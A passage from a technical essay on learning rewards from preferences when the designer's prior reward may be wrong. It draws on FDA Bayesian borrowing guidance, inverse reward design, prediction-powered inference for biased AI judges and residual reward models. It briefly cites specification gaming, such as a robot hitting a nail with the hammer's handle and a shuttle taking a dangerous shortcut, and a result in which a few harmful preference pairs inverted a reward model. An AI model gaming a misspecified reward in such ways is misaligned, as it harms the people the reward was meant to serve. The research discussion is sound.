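The pricing result assumes a simpler relationship between features and outcomes than the Bradley–Terry model does. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) measures the bias of old data separately in each direction, meaning each combination of features. This would help when a designer is right about comfort but wrong about speed. However, the paper leaves to future work generalised linear models, which include Bradley–Terry with a weighted sum of features. Neural reward models are even further from the cases theorists have analysed.

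Kopp-Schneider and colleagues' assumptions fit the shuttle example well. The designer fixes the prior before any passenger answers, and the number of passengers who choose the faster ride contains all the information their answers give about θ. But nobody requires a reward learner to keep false positives below 5%, so the theorem limits a learner only if its operator adopts such a rule. The harm from moderate conflict in the shuttle table doesn't depend on whether the operator does.

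### What the FDA's draft guidance asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to decide what evidence makes borrowing acceptable. Its *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) is a non-binding draft that the agency released in January and marked "Not for Implementation". The FDA still called it a draft in October 2026, according to the listing for CITI Program's *Navigating the FDA Bayesian Draft Guidance*, a session that the agency hosted that month.

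Companies should specify the prior fully in the trial's protocol and explain why they need to borrow. They should review all the relevant evidence, including any that suggests the drug doesn't work, and list the sources they left out and explain why. They should show that they didn't choose studies for their favourable results. The FDA adds that it can help to choose the borrowing method before seeing the results of the trials being borrowed from.

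The FDA guidance doesn't require a particular discounting method. It describes fixed discounting as simpler and adaptive discounting as better protected against conflict between the prior and the data, but notes that adaptive methods have more settings to justify. For a mixture prior, the hardest setting to choose is the weight. The FDA illustrates the need for discounting with a children's trial that borrows from adult results. Without discounting, the adult results could meet the criteria for success on their own, and would often overwhelm the children's results.

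The FDA takes its formal definition of prior–data conflict from Evans and Moshonov, whose test appears in an earlier section. Before the trial, companies should simulate a broad range of true effects, including no effect, that covers plausible degrees of conflict. Afterwards, they should report whether a conflict occurred and how the conclusions change under other reasonable priors.

The FDA allows two approaches to error rates. A company can adjust a trial's criterion for success to keep the false-positive rate at a conventional level, usually 2.5%. The agency suggests this mainly for trials that don't borrow. If the company and the FDA agree, a trial that borrows can instead count as successful when the posterior probability of a large enough benefit passes a threshold. The company then uses simulations to estimate, for example, the share of successful trials in which the drug really worked.

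The guidance distinguishes the analysis prior, which the trial will use, from the design priors, which generate the true effects in the simulations. Some design priors should be pessimistic. Otherwise the simulations would be based on the assumption that the trial is supposed to check.

The FDA also advises against using the rise in false positives to measure how much a trial borrows. The agency considers it inconsistent to judge a prior that predicts a benefit only by how the trial performs when there is none. It prefers measures such as the prior effective sample size, calculated over the whole range of plausible results.

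In effect, the agency accepts Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues' conclusion that strict error control and useful borrowing are incompatible. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) suggests that the effect of tuning a Bayesian rule to a conventional error rate needs more research. But for trials with a uniformly most powerful test, the proof already shows that such tuning removes any gain in power.

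The Biotechnology Innovation Organization worried that companies could find parts of the draft too burdensome, including its expectations for priors, borrowing and documentation, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals.

### Applying the requirements to a reward learner

Three of these requirements would transfer to reward learning with little change.

After 50 answers, the shuttle's estimate of θ can be anywhere from −1 to +0.24, depending on the prior's weight, so a designer who chooses the weight after seeing the preferences can choose the conclusion. The designer can prevent this by fixing the weight before anyone looks at the preferences. An adaptive method sets the weight from the preferences, so the designer would instead record the method's settings in advance, such as a mixture's starting weight and vague component.

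The designer can also simulate wrong priors, as in the shuttle table. For each of several true rewards, the designer generates artificial answers, runs the learner exactly as planned, and records the error and the resulting behaviour. The true rewards mustn't come only from the designer's beliefs. If the designer draws θ from N(1, 0.25²), the ordinary normal prior has a typical error of about 0.20 and looks like the best choice, but its error at θ = 0 is 0.63. The simulations should include moderately wrong priors as well as priors with reversed signs, because testing only reversed priors would make the adaptive methods appear to have almost no downside.

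This takes little computation for a reward with a few terms. With a neural network, every artificial data set requires another round of training, so a designer might test only a few errors. Simulated answers also follow the choice formula we give them, and they can't reveal a problem that nobody thought to simulate, such as the dangerous shortcut.

Finally, the designer can report how wrong the prior would have to be to change the result. *Testing for treatment effect twice using internal and external controls* calls this the tipping point. For a trial, it is the amount of bias in the external controls that would overturn a significant result, and the conclusion is fragile if that much bias is plausible.

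With the normal prior, the shuttle speeds up after 50 comparisons because its estimate is +0.24. The estimate would be zero if the designer had centred the prior on 0.61 instead of 1. An error of 0.39 in the designer's guess is therefore enough to reverse the shuttle's behaviour, and the passengers' answers suggest an error of 2. Comparing these two errors shows that the result should not be trusted.

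With the mixture, the estimate is −0.98 and the shuttle slows down. Only a starting weight above 99.999% would have reversed this, so the conclusion is robust to the designer's choice of weight. But that threshold applies only to speed, not to braking or comfort, so a reward with several terms needs a threshold for each.

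## Learning how far to trust a supplied reward

The clinical-trial methods require someone to declare a number, such as the standard deviation of the designer's prior, but a handwritten reward doesn't come with one. Machine-learning researchers have tried to infer how far to trust a supplied reward from other evidence, such as where the designer tested it or how well an agent performs when following it.

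### Reading a written reward in context

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence about the true one, but only for the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, and tests it on maps that contain only grass and dirt. After deployment, the robot comes across lava, which the reward doesn't penalise, and drives through it.

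Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features with weights w*, and the designer writes down weights w̃. The method assumes that

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × average true reward in training of an agent that follows w̃)

A designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour in the training environment. β measures how reliably the designer chooses such a reward. Bayes' rule then inverts the formula to give a distribution over w*.

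No training map contains lava, so the lava weight does not affect the true reward any agent earns in training. Every lava weight therefore fits the reward the engineer wrote equally well, and the robot's beliefs about lava stay as wide as they were at the start, while its beliefs about grass become much narrower. The normal priors in earlier sections used one declared width for the designer's whole reward, whereas this method infers a separate width for each feature from what the designer tested.

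The exact calculation takes a lot of computation because it requires planning with every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest approximating it by finding the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, pretending that an expert demonstrated it β times, and running a standard algorithm for learning from demonstrations. So β works like a prior effective sample size, counted in demonstrations.

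A robot that maximises average reward over its beliefs acts as if the average were certain, so being uncertain about lava doesn't keep it out of the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot draw several reward functions from its beliefs and score each square of the map by the lowest reward any of them gave it.

Inverse Reward Design trained on maps with 70% dirt and 30% grass, then tested on maps with 5% lava and counted the runs that entered it. When the cautious robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, it avoided the lava much more reliably than a robot that took the written reward literally. It still did so with only 50 raw sensor readings and no indicator for lava. Both robots did worse when the designer had defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The cautious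 robot had to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels with a weighted sum of raw sensor readings, which is harder than when the written reward is itself such a sum. The cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a pot of gold.

### When the written reward fails in training too

The formula assumes that the written reward works well in training. That is reasonable if the designer watched the agent during training and revised the reward until the agent behaved well. It is a poor assumption for an untested reward written by a language model, or for the reward written by the shuttle designer, who never consulted passengers.

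Suppose the shuttle's designer could have written either +1 or −1 for speed, and that a shuttle following +1 always takes the faster ride. Under the formula, the designer writes +1 with probability σ(βθ). With β = 5, this is 99.3% if passengers like speed (θ = 1) and 0.7% if they dislike it (θ = −1). The written +1 is therefore evidence favoring the view that passengers like speed by 148 to 1, although they actually dislike it. If θ can only be 1 or −1, passengers need to give about 11 typical answers to cancel this evidence, or about 108 with β = 50.

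Inverse reward design therefore works well for a missing term, such as the shuttle's penalty for harsh braking, if the test routes involved no harsh braking. But it makes a reversed term worse, because it treats the designer's mistake as an informed choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' errors is simple and leave systematic errors to future work.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaces the single written reward with a series of questions. In each one, the designer picks the best reward function from a small set that the algorithm has chosen to be as informative as possible. Someone who would pay $3 to avoid an overnight flight might forget to say so if the best flight in training was a daytime one anyway. A question that offers only a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime one reveals the preference.

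In simulations, as few as five small questions, even randomly chosen ones, led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. After only one question, larger sets of rewards did better. The answers came from a simulated designer who judges behaviour by the true reward, with some noise. A real designer who is wrong about what passengers like would give wrong answers to these questions too.

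### What to believe when two rewards conflict

A second reward function can be learned from preferences, and it may contradict the supplied one. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, consider Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. An algorithm that learns from her words confidently concludes that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her choices confidently concludes that she prefers cake. At least one of them relies on a wrong assumption about Alice, but we can't tell which.

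Multiplying the two likelihoods, as Bayes' rule recommends for independent evidence, doesn't help here, because every candidate reward is very unlikely under one source or the other. With equal normal errors, the result is a compromise halfway between the two rewards, just as certain as if they had agreed. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the learner should become less certain, and propose four criteria for the distribution it ends up with:

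- It should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case each source is wrong about different features.
- It should include the trade-offs in between. If one source cares mostly about a flight's price and the other about its length, the truth may lie somewhere in the middle.
- If both sources lead to the same behaviour, the distribution should recommend that behaviour.
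- It should give the two sources' preferred behaviours about equal probability.

The first and third criteria can conflict, because relying more on what the sources agree about leaves us less protected if both sources are wrong.

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) mixes behaviours instead of reward weights. To draw one reward, it picks a random proportion b, simulates a set of runs in which a proportion b follow the first reward and the rest follow the second, and fits a single reward to the whole set. MIRD meets the third and fourth criteria but not the first two. A variant, MIRD-IF, starts from all the feature-by-feature combinations of the two rewards. This satisfies the first two criteria but weakens the third, and the number of combinations doubles with each feature on which the sources differ.

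Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested seven ways of combining rewards in a small simulated kitchen. An agent could turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but could not reverse any of these steps. Its planner penalised any action that would make a reward that might be correct harder to achieve later.

In one test, the first reward gave 3 points for cake and the second gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. With MIRD, the agent made dough, which kept cake and toast available but ruled out pasta. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour alone because cake and toast might both be worthless. Which behaviour is right depends on the criterion. In a second test, both sources favoured cake, and the agent made one with every method except the normal-error method. That method's distribution had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which left a 22% chance that cake was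 bad.

For the shuttle, MIRD would produce rewards ranging from one that strongly favors speed to one that strongly penalizes it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that following any of these rewards is no worse than following the worse of the two sources, but this guarantee is weak when one source is a reversed prior. The method also takes two finished reward functions as input, so with its default settings a reward fitted to 5 answers counts as much as one fitted to 5,000. It is more useful as a temporary measure when the learner can't tell a reversed prior from inverted labels. The shuttle can then avoid irreversible actions and ask for help until it learns more.

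### Tuning the weight on the true reward

If an agent can observe the true reward, it can simply check whether the supplied reward helps. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, study tasks in which the true reward is correct but rare, and a designer adds a shaping reward to guide the agent. They train the agent on

true reward + z(s, a) × shaping reward

where the weight z can differ for every situation s and action a, and can be negative. An inner loop improves the agent's policy on this sum. An outer loop adjusts z so that the resulting policy earns more true reward. The difficulty is working out how a change in z would alter the policy, and the paper offers three approximations.

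The first experiments used a pole balanced on a moving cart. The true reward was −1 when the pole fell and 0 otherwise, and the longest possible run was 200 steps. When the cart could only push left or right, a standard learning algorithm (PPO) averaged about 170 steps without shaping and nearly reached 200 with a helpful shaping reward. When the cart could vary its force, two of the three approximations raised the average weight from 1.0, one to 1.5 and the other to 1.8.

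Next, Hu and colleagues reversed the shaping reward, so it penalised the agent for straightening the pole. Agents that added this reward at full weight performed poorly throughout training. With variable force, one adaptive method reached about 130 steps and the other two about 180, close to PPO's result without shaping. The methods had learned negative weights, which turned the harmful reward into a helpful one. When the researchers kept these weights and trained a new policy from scratch, it learned faster and ended up performing better than PPO without shaping.

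A single weight for the whole shaping reward worked even better in both of these tests, where the shaping was either all good or all bad. It did worse than the adaptive methods in a test where the shaping reward was helpful when the pole leaned right and harmful when it leaned left. As with the power prior, a single weight is quick to learn but can't separate the good parts of a reward from the bad.

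Another experiment used five simulated robots with a shaping reward for using little force, which conflicted with moving well. On a one-legged hopping robot, two of the adaptive methods did far better than the alternatives. Both first reduced the force, then increased it again as they learned from the true reward that gentle movements scored poorly.

The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such methods add a further level of optimisation. It also describes settings in which potential-based shaping seriously slows learning, so a prior reward added this way can make training worse even though it never changes which policy is best.

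A preference learner can't copy this method directly because it never observes the true reward. It could use a reward fitted to people's answers, but the weight would be only as reliable as that fit. The calibration slope is a simpler substitute. It is also a single weight that can turn negative, and it requires only comparisons. For the shuttle, 50 typical answers are enough to establish the slope's sign.

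### Choosing the weight on new feedback

Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits*, choose how much weight to give prior labels by testing different weights on feedback as it arrives. A contextual bandit is a bandit problem in which the learner gets some information before each choice. For example, a news site might use a reader's profile to pick an article, then measure how long the reader stays. Editors can label some examples beforehand to give the system a warm start, but readers may not share the editors' taste.

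Treating the old warm-start labels like new feedback can leave a learner far worse off than ignoring them. Suppose the old labels make the second of two options look worse by a small margin, Δ/2, when it is actually better by Δ/2. With enough old labels (a number proportional to 1/Δ³), a standard UCB learner won't try the better option for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with 1/Δ.

Their algorithm, ARRoW-CB, works as follows:

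1. Choose a set of candidate weights, from relying entirely on the old labels to ignoring them.
2. For each candidate, train a policy on the old and new data combined with that weight.
3. When new feedback arrives, score each candidate's policy on it before training on it.
4. Act mainly on the candidate with the lowest total cost so far, but choose at random in a small share of rounds.

The random choices matter because they produce feedback on actions that a learner following the old labels would avoid. The algorithm's regret bound is no worse than that of the same kind of learner without a warm start, apart from a small term that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. This is compatible with Cheung and Lyu's result that no method can beat UCB without a limit on the bias, because the bound here is compared with that of a learner that also explores at random, a weaker standard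 than UCB.

Zhang and colleagues tested ARRoW-CB on 524 classification datasets, using between 0.5% and 4% of each as the warm start. In the harshest test, they made every warm-start label wrong by changing it to the next class, which reverses the labels when there are only two classes. Ignoring the warm start worked best in this test, and ARRoW-CB did slightly worse. The gap narrowed when the share of random choices rose from 1.25% to 10%, because the algorithm detected the bad labels sooner. ARRoW-CB beat every alternative when only a quarter of the labels were wrong in this way. When the labels were correct, only a policy that relied on them completely did better. ARRoW-CB was the only method they tried that was consistently close to the best.

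A version with eight candidate weights generally did better than one that could only choose between the old labels and the new feedback, so partial trust was useful. In theory, though, an all-or-nothing choice looks nearly as good.

This approach transfers easily to preferences. We can train several copies of the reward model with different prior weights, have each predict every new answer before training on it, and use the copy with the lowest total loss. For the shuttle, the vague prior's total loss after 50 comparisons is more than 11 nats lower than that of the designer's prior, so the choice is clear. Early on, though, one or two answers can change which copy has the lowest loss, so the learner may switch abruptly between copies. Averaging the copies, as a mixture prior does, avoids these switches. With eight equally weighted copies, the average's total loss is at most ln 8, or about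 2.1 nats, higher than the best copy's.

### AI labels in place of a designer's reward

In language-model training, the supplied reward often comes from another language model that compares pairs of responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as using an AI's estimate of the probability that a person prefers one response to the other in place of the actual probability. It reports that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue at a much lower cost. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the two probabilities.

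We can think of AI labels as a prior reward with a very large effective sample size. If a language model labels 10,000 pairs, picks the faster ride 73% of the time, and we pool its answers with the passengers', it will take about 10,000 passengers to bring the estimate of θ down to zero. *ABC-Align* (2026) also points out that the errors in AI labels are systematic, so collecting more labels doesn't average the errors away.

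Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to remove this bias. People label n pairs, and the AI labels the same n pairs plus a much larger number N of similar ones. The estimate of how often people prefer the faster ride is

human share on the n pairs + λ × (AI share on the N pairs − AI share on the n pairs)

The pairs are of the same kind, so the two AI shares are equal on average and the term in brackets averages zero, however biased the AI is. The term is meant to reduce noise. If the faster ride happens to be attractive in unusually many of the n pairs, a good AI judge will also pick it unusually often in those pairs, and the correction will lower the estimate.

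The original method fixed λ at 1. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, show that the best weight for estimating an average is

λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f))

where Y is the human label and f the AI's. We can estimate all of this from the labels themselves. If the AI's labels are unrelated to people's, λ is about 0 and the method ignores them. If they tend to be opposite, λ is negative.

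Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 1 and the AI's predictions add noise with a standard deviation of 2, as in one of the simulations. Giving the predictions full weight (λ = 1) makes the confidence interval about twice as wide as using human labels alone. The best weight, about 0.2, makes it about 11% narrower than using human labels alone. In the simulations, tuning the weight was essentially never worse than either ignoring the predictions or giving them full weight. It also beat both on satellite data about deforestation in the Amazon when most of the 1,596 regions had human labels.

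The possible saving depends only on the correlation between human and AI labels. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) gives the share of human labels saved as the square of the correlation. If both kinds of label are split evenly between the two options, this means:

| AI agrees with people | Correlation | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0.8 | 64% |
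| 75% | 0.5 | 25% |
| 50% | 0 | None |
| 10% | −0.8 | 64% |

A judge that is almost always wrong is as useful as one that is almost always right, as long as λ can be negative. For some models, including logistic regression, a negative λ can make the fitting problem hard to solve. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest either limiting λ to between 0 and 1, which discards a judge that is almost always wrong, or using a one-step approximation that keeps it.

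This seems to avoid the trade-off in the previous section, where a learner couldn't gain from a good prior without risking a loss from a bad one. It does so by giving up most of the possible gain. The method uses only how the AI's predictions vary from pair to pair, never their average. In the shuttle example all the pairs are alike, so the designer's prior makes the same prediction for each one. Var(f) is then zero and the method gains nothing from the prior, whereas a mixture prior would use that prediction and sometimes be wrong.

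The guarantee also requires large samples and human labels on a representative set of pairs. If people label only the easy pairs, the two AI shares no longer match on average and the bias returns. The theory covers Bradley–Terry models that score each option by a weighted sum of features, which are a form of logistic regression. Fitting a large neural network doesn't meet its conditions.

### Correcting AI preferences with a few human ones

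Several papers from 2026 apply similar ideas to language models. *ABC-Align* corrects AI labels during training and adapts the strength of the correction. When used to train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on school mathematics, it did better than the alternatives whatever share of the problems had verified answers, and its lead was largest when the fewest did. The paper also cites a result that if the AI judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half, however many AI labels there are. This limit applies to a developer whose newest model is as good as any available judge.

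*DIAL* (2026) first corrects for AI judges' known tendency to favour a response because of its position. It then uses a small number of human comparisons to decide how much weight to give the corrected AI preferences. The method needs far fewer human labels when the AI preferences are good, and relies more on the human data when they are poor.

Removing other faults is harder. Many AI judges prefer longer answers, but longer answers may also be better, and we can't tell from a judge's choices alone whether it is favoring length or quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) concludes that any correction for length therefore rests on an assumption in the prior. This is a version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, with an AI judge in place of an irrational person. The paper proposes testing the assumption with a few trusted labels for each judge and task, or by showing the judge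 the same content in longer and shorter forms. Among fifteen real judges, the preference for length was strong in cheap models and absent in frontier ones, so a correction that helps with one judge could introduce an error with another.

### What it takes to discover a bad source

The methods differ most in the evidence that could reveal a reversed source.

| Method | Evidence that the source is bad | Response to a fully reversed source |
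|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | None, since it assumes good behaviour in training | Becomes more confident in the wrong direction |
| Active inverse reward design | The designer's choices between other rewards | Corrects it if the designer recognises the bad behaviour |
| MIRD | A second reward that disagrees | Keeps both possibilities open |
| Adaptive shaping weights | The true reward, observed during training | Learns a negative weight |
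| ARRoW-CB | Costs of its own actions, including random ones | Stops using it |
| Prediction-powered inference | Human and AI labels on the same pairs | Learns a negative weight, or zero if it limits λ |

The shuttle's learner has only passengers' comparisons, so it can't use adaptive shaping weights in their original form. It can validate on new answers, as ARRoW-CB does, whenever it has a prior reward and a stream of preferences. Prediction-powered inference fits better when a language model can label thousands of varied pairs cheaply.

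Both depend on which pairs people see. In the earlier example, the dangerous shortcut appeared in only five of 100 pairs, so if passengers label a random 50 of those pairs, two or three will involve it. A single overall weight on the prior would stay high because the prior predicts nearly all the other labels correctly, and the shuttle would still take the shortcut.

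## Learning a correction on top of the prior reward

A correction that varies with the situation can, at least in principle, repair one bad manoeuvre without also discounting everything the prior gets right, which a single weight can't do. Cao and colleagues use the term "residual reward model" for a prior reward combined with a learned correction. They tested it with several kinds of prior, including one with its sign flipped, the mistake the shuttle's designer made.

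### How the model works

The learned reward for taking action a in situation s is

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + g(s, a, r₀(s, a))

Here r₀ is the fixed prior reward, and g is a neural network that learns the correction. The network takes the situation, the action, and the prior's value as inputs. To train it, we add up r over each of two clips, turn the difference between the sums into a preference probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and adjust g to reduce the cross-entropy loss.

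Cao and colleagues built this on a learner that has no prior reward. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, describe how that learner works:

1. The agent explores on its own, earning points for reaching situations unlike those it has already visited.
2. A person compares short clips of its behaviour, and a network fits a reward to the answers.
3. The agent trains on that reward. Whenever the reward changes, the program recalculates the reward for everything the agent has done so far.
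4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat.

Step 1 is useful because an untrained agent moves at random, and people struggle to judge clips of random movement. Cao and colleagues leave it out, since a prior reward already gives the agent something to aim for. Step 3 matters more when the prior is wrong. Without the recalculation, the agent would keep learning from rewards that the correction has since changed.

### Where the penalty comes from

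Suppose that we start with a normal distribution for the reward of each step, centred on r₀ with variance v. Taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule gives

log p(r | answers) = log p(answers | r) − (r − r₀)² / (2v) + constant

The first term on the right is minus the cross-entropy loss, and r − r₀ is the correction g. The most probable reward is therefore the one that minimises

cross-entropy loss + g² / (2v)

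The penalty on the correction is the prior weight under another name. For the shuttle, 1/v is 16, or about 81 comparisons.

This only works if the loss is a sum over comparisons. Machine-learning code usually minimises the average, and then we also have to divide the penalty by the number of comparisons. Otherwise, the prior gets stronger with every answer. The shuttle's estimate would stay at about +0.97 however many passengers responded, whereas the correct formula brings it down to +0.16 after 50.

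In practice, Cao and colleagues drop the penalty and pass the network's output through a tanh function, which keeps g between −1 and 1. This amounts to replacing the normal prior with a flat one, under which every reward within 1 of the designer's value is equally plausible and anything further away is impossible. Within that range, the prior is worth almost no comparisons, though it still has a slight effect because g starts near zero and takes time to move. No number of comparisons can move the reward outside that range.

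### How wrong the prior can be

Suppose the prior gives step A a reward that is Δ higher than step B's, but people prefer B. The learned reward gives A a lead of

Δ + g(A) − g(B)

Since g(A) is above −1 and g(B) is below 1, this lead is always more than Δ − 2. The correction can put B ahead only if Δ is less than 2. For two clips of equal length, the same limit applies to the average gap per step.

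The designer's choice of units therefore determines which mistakes the learner can fix. For the shuttle, we can treat each ride as a single step. Passengers' true θ is −1, so the faster ride should score 1 lower than the slower one. The table shows where the learner ends up after unlimited answers.

| Prior's points per unit of speed | Possible learned values of θ | Final estimate | Predicted share choosing the faster ride |
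|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.5 to 2.5 | −1 | 27% |
| 1 | −1 to 3 | Just above −1 | 27% |
| 2 | 0 to 4 | Just above 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | Just above 1 | 73% |
| 10 | 8 to 12 | Just above 8 | 99.97% |

All five priors favour the faster ride, and a shuttle that maximised any of them would drive the same way. But with 3 points per unit, the learner can ask a million passengers and still predict 73%, which is what the original designer believed before asking anyone.

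Rescaling the prior before training can prevent this, but the details matter. Two simple formulas are

(r₀ − min) / (max − min)

2 (r₀ − min) / (max − min) − 1

where min and max are the prior's lowest and highest values. They look interchangeable. However, scaling the prior to lie between 0 and 1 makes the largest possible gap 1, so the correction can reverse any pair of steps. Scaling it to lie between −1 and 1 makes the largest gap 2, and the correction can then bring the best and worst steps almost level but never swap them. Both formulas are also sensitive to outliers. If a rare crash scores −1,000, ordinary steps all end up within a tiny range, and the correction can overrule the prior on them with very little effort.

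The correction often needs to reverse the prior reward's preference only slightly, because rewards add up over a clip. Cao and colleagues used clips of 50 steps. If the corrected reward favours the right clip by 0.1 per step, that clip's total reward is higher by 5, and the model predicts that 99.3% of people will choose it.

GPT-5's reward for the two-legged walker gives half the maximum for standing still, an error small enough for the correction to handle. Under this reward, a walker that stumbles forward, with half marks for both speed and posture, gets no more than a motionless one, so the agent has no reason to risk a first step. The benchmark instead multiplies the posture score by (5 × speed score + 1) / 6, which gives the stumbling walker 0.29 and the motionless one 0.17. Even if we double these figures to match GPT-5's scale, the correction only has to create a gap of about 0.25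 between the two.

### Why not fine-tune the prior instead?

If the prior reward is a neural network, we could skip the correction and continue training that network on preferences. This approach stalled in Cao and colleagues' button-pressing task, where the gradient almost disappeared when training switched from demonstrations to preferences.

When a network is confidently wrong about a comparison, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is close to its maximum, so a tiny gradient suggests that something inside the network is shrinking it. A tanh output can do this, because at an output of 0.99 it passes on only 2% of the gradient. The correction network also ends in a tanh, but its output starts near zero, where the tanh passes on almost all of the gradient.

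Fine-tuning may not usually stall. According to *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025), training a reward on demonstrations and then fine-tuning it on preferences works well in practice, although the network may forget information that only the demonstrations contained. Fine-tuning can also change a reward model far too much. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain inverted a state-of-the-art reward model's preferences in seven other domains.

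Fine-tuning may barely change the prior reward or may reverse it entirely, and no number chosen beforehand determines which. Learning a separate correction at least keeps the original reward available for inspection.

### Results with helpful priors

Cao and colleagues tested their model on simulated robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button or unlocking a door, and on movement tasks like the walker. They ran their main experiments with five random seeds. A program answered the comparisons in place of a person, always choosing the clip with the higher true reward. In the standard set-up, it answered 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps, or 10,000 over a million steps.

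Prior rewards from hand-written rules, a language model, and demonstrations could all speed up learning compared with PEBBLE. On the door-unlocking task, agents trained on a prior reward alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, and adding the correction raised this to 100%.

A prior that covers only part of a task can still help if it covers the right part. Rewarding the arm for getting close to an object helped more than rewarding it for getting the object close to its target, because the arm has to reach the object before any clip can show the object moving.

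The quality of the prior matters more when there are fewer comparisons. When Cao and colleagues cut the total to 1,000 on the button-pressing task, PEBBLE's success rate without a prior was 59%. Adding the best hand-written prior raised it to 97%, but adding the mediocre prior learned from demonstrations lowered it to 46%.

They also trained agents in simulation and transferred them to a real robot arm. When the task was to pick up a cube and move it to a goal, the model with a prior succeeded in 95% of trials after 800,000 training steps, while PEBBLE never succeeded.

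### Mistaken labels and human volunteers

Real people make mistakes, so Cao and colleagues also tested two kinds of unreliable answers on the button-pressing task. In one test, the program chose each answer with the probability the Bradley–Terry formula gives under the true reward. In the other, it flipped 10% of its answers at random. The table shows the success rates.

| Prior reward | Bradley–Terry answers | 10% of answers flipped |
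|---|---|---|
| None (PEBBLE) | 75% | 18% |
| Hand-written, whole task | 86% | 33% |
| Hand-written, arm close to object | 86% | 34% |
| Hand-written, object close to target | 75% | 17% |
| Learned from demonstrations | 69% | 35% |

With flipped answers, three of the four priors nearly doubled PEBBLE's success rate, but only to about a third. Random flips may do so much damage because the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that mistakes happen mainly when two clips are close in reward. If the reward gap is 5, a correct label has a loss of 0.007 and a flipped one 5.007, so one flipped label adds as much loss as about 750 correct ones. With 10% of labels flipped, the loss on clear-cut pairs is lowest when the gap is only 2.2. The network then has to flatten the reward or memorise the mistakes. A fixed prior reward isn't affected by the labels, so it can keep guiding the agent while the correction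 is unreliable.

This protection depends on the prior being helpful. If the prior were reversed, the flipped labels would agree with it, and only the correction would point the right way. Adding a fixed error rate to the choice formula, as Christiano and colleagues did, would address the flipped labels more directly.

In the small human study, volunteers compared clips of a robot arm opening a window, answering 20 questions every 10,000 steps until they reached 400. The agent with a prior learned faster than PEBBLE, which is some evidence that the method can work with a few hundred human answers. However, the screen displayed each clip's total reward to help people who couldn't decide, so their answers weren't fully independent of the reward function. The prior, a rule for moving the object toward its target, was also helpful, so the study didn't test whether people can correct a bad one.

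### Choosing the prior by its agreement with preferences

Cao and colleagues' learner uses whatever prior it receives. In *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026), a language model instead writes four candidate rewards at a time, and the learner keeps the one that correctly predicts the largest share of the preferences collected so far. A second network then learns a correction, much as before.

Earlier systems picked the candidate reward whose agent completed the task most often. On a hammering task, that can favour a reward for driving in the nail by any means, so the robot hits the nail with the hammer's handle. Checking candidates against preferences can rule out such a reward, and is quick because it doesn't require training a new agent for each one.

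On seven simulated robot-arm tasks, the full method succeeded 99% of the time on average, with three runs per task. The selected reward and the correction were both necessary on the harder tasks. For hammering, the selected reward alone succeeded 54% of the time, the correction alone 49%, and the two together 98%.

The preferences came from a vision-language model, which chose the better clip 51.5% of the time, chose the worse one 15% of the time and otherwise gave no preference. When it did choose, it was wrong about 23% of the time. Random flips at less than half that rate limited Cao and colleagues' model to a success rate of about 35% or less. The vision-language model's mistakes may do less harm because they probably involve clips that are hard to tell apart, whereas random flips also affect obvious cases.

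Ni and colleagues clip both the selected reward and the correction to between −0.5 and 0.5. The largest possible gap between two values of the selected reward is then 1, which the correction can close but not reverse. Clipping can also erase a distinction that the original reward got right, since rewards of 3 and 10 both become 0.5.

Selecting the best candidate also doesn't test whether the prior conflicts with the preferences. The learner keeps the highest-scoring reward even if it predicts only 30% of the preferences, so if all four candidates reward the shuttle for speed, the learner will still select one of them. A minimum score would fix this, but the calibration slope or a running likelihood ratio would be better because both account for the prior's confidence.

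### What happened with a reversed prior

To test a badly wrong prior, Cao and colleagues flipped the sign of a hand-written reward that covered the whole task. An agent trained on this reward alone learned nothing useful. With the correction, the agent still reached 100% success at pressing the button.

For about the first 30,000 steps, the reversed prior made up most of the total reward. The correction then grew larger than the prior and began to cancel it. By 50,000 steps, the learned reward agreed with the true reward on nearly 100% of comparisons. This took roughly 500 answers (50 every 5,000 steps), more than the volunteers gave in the whole window-opening study. The answers were also perfectly reliable, unlike those people would give.

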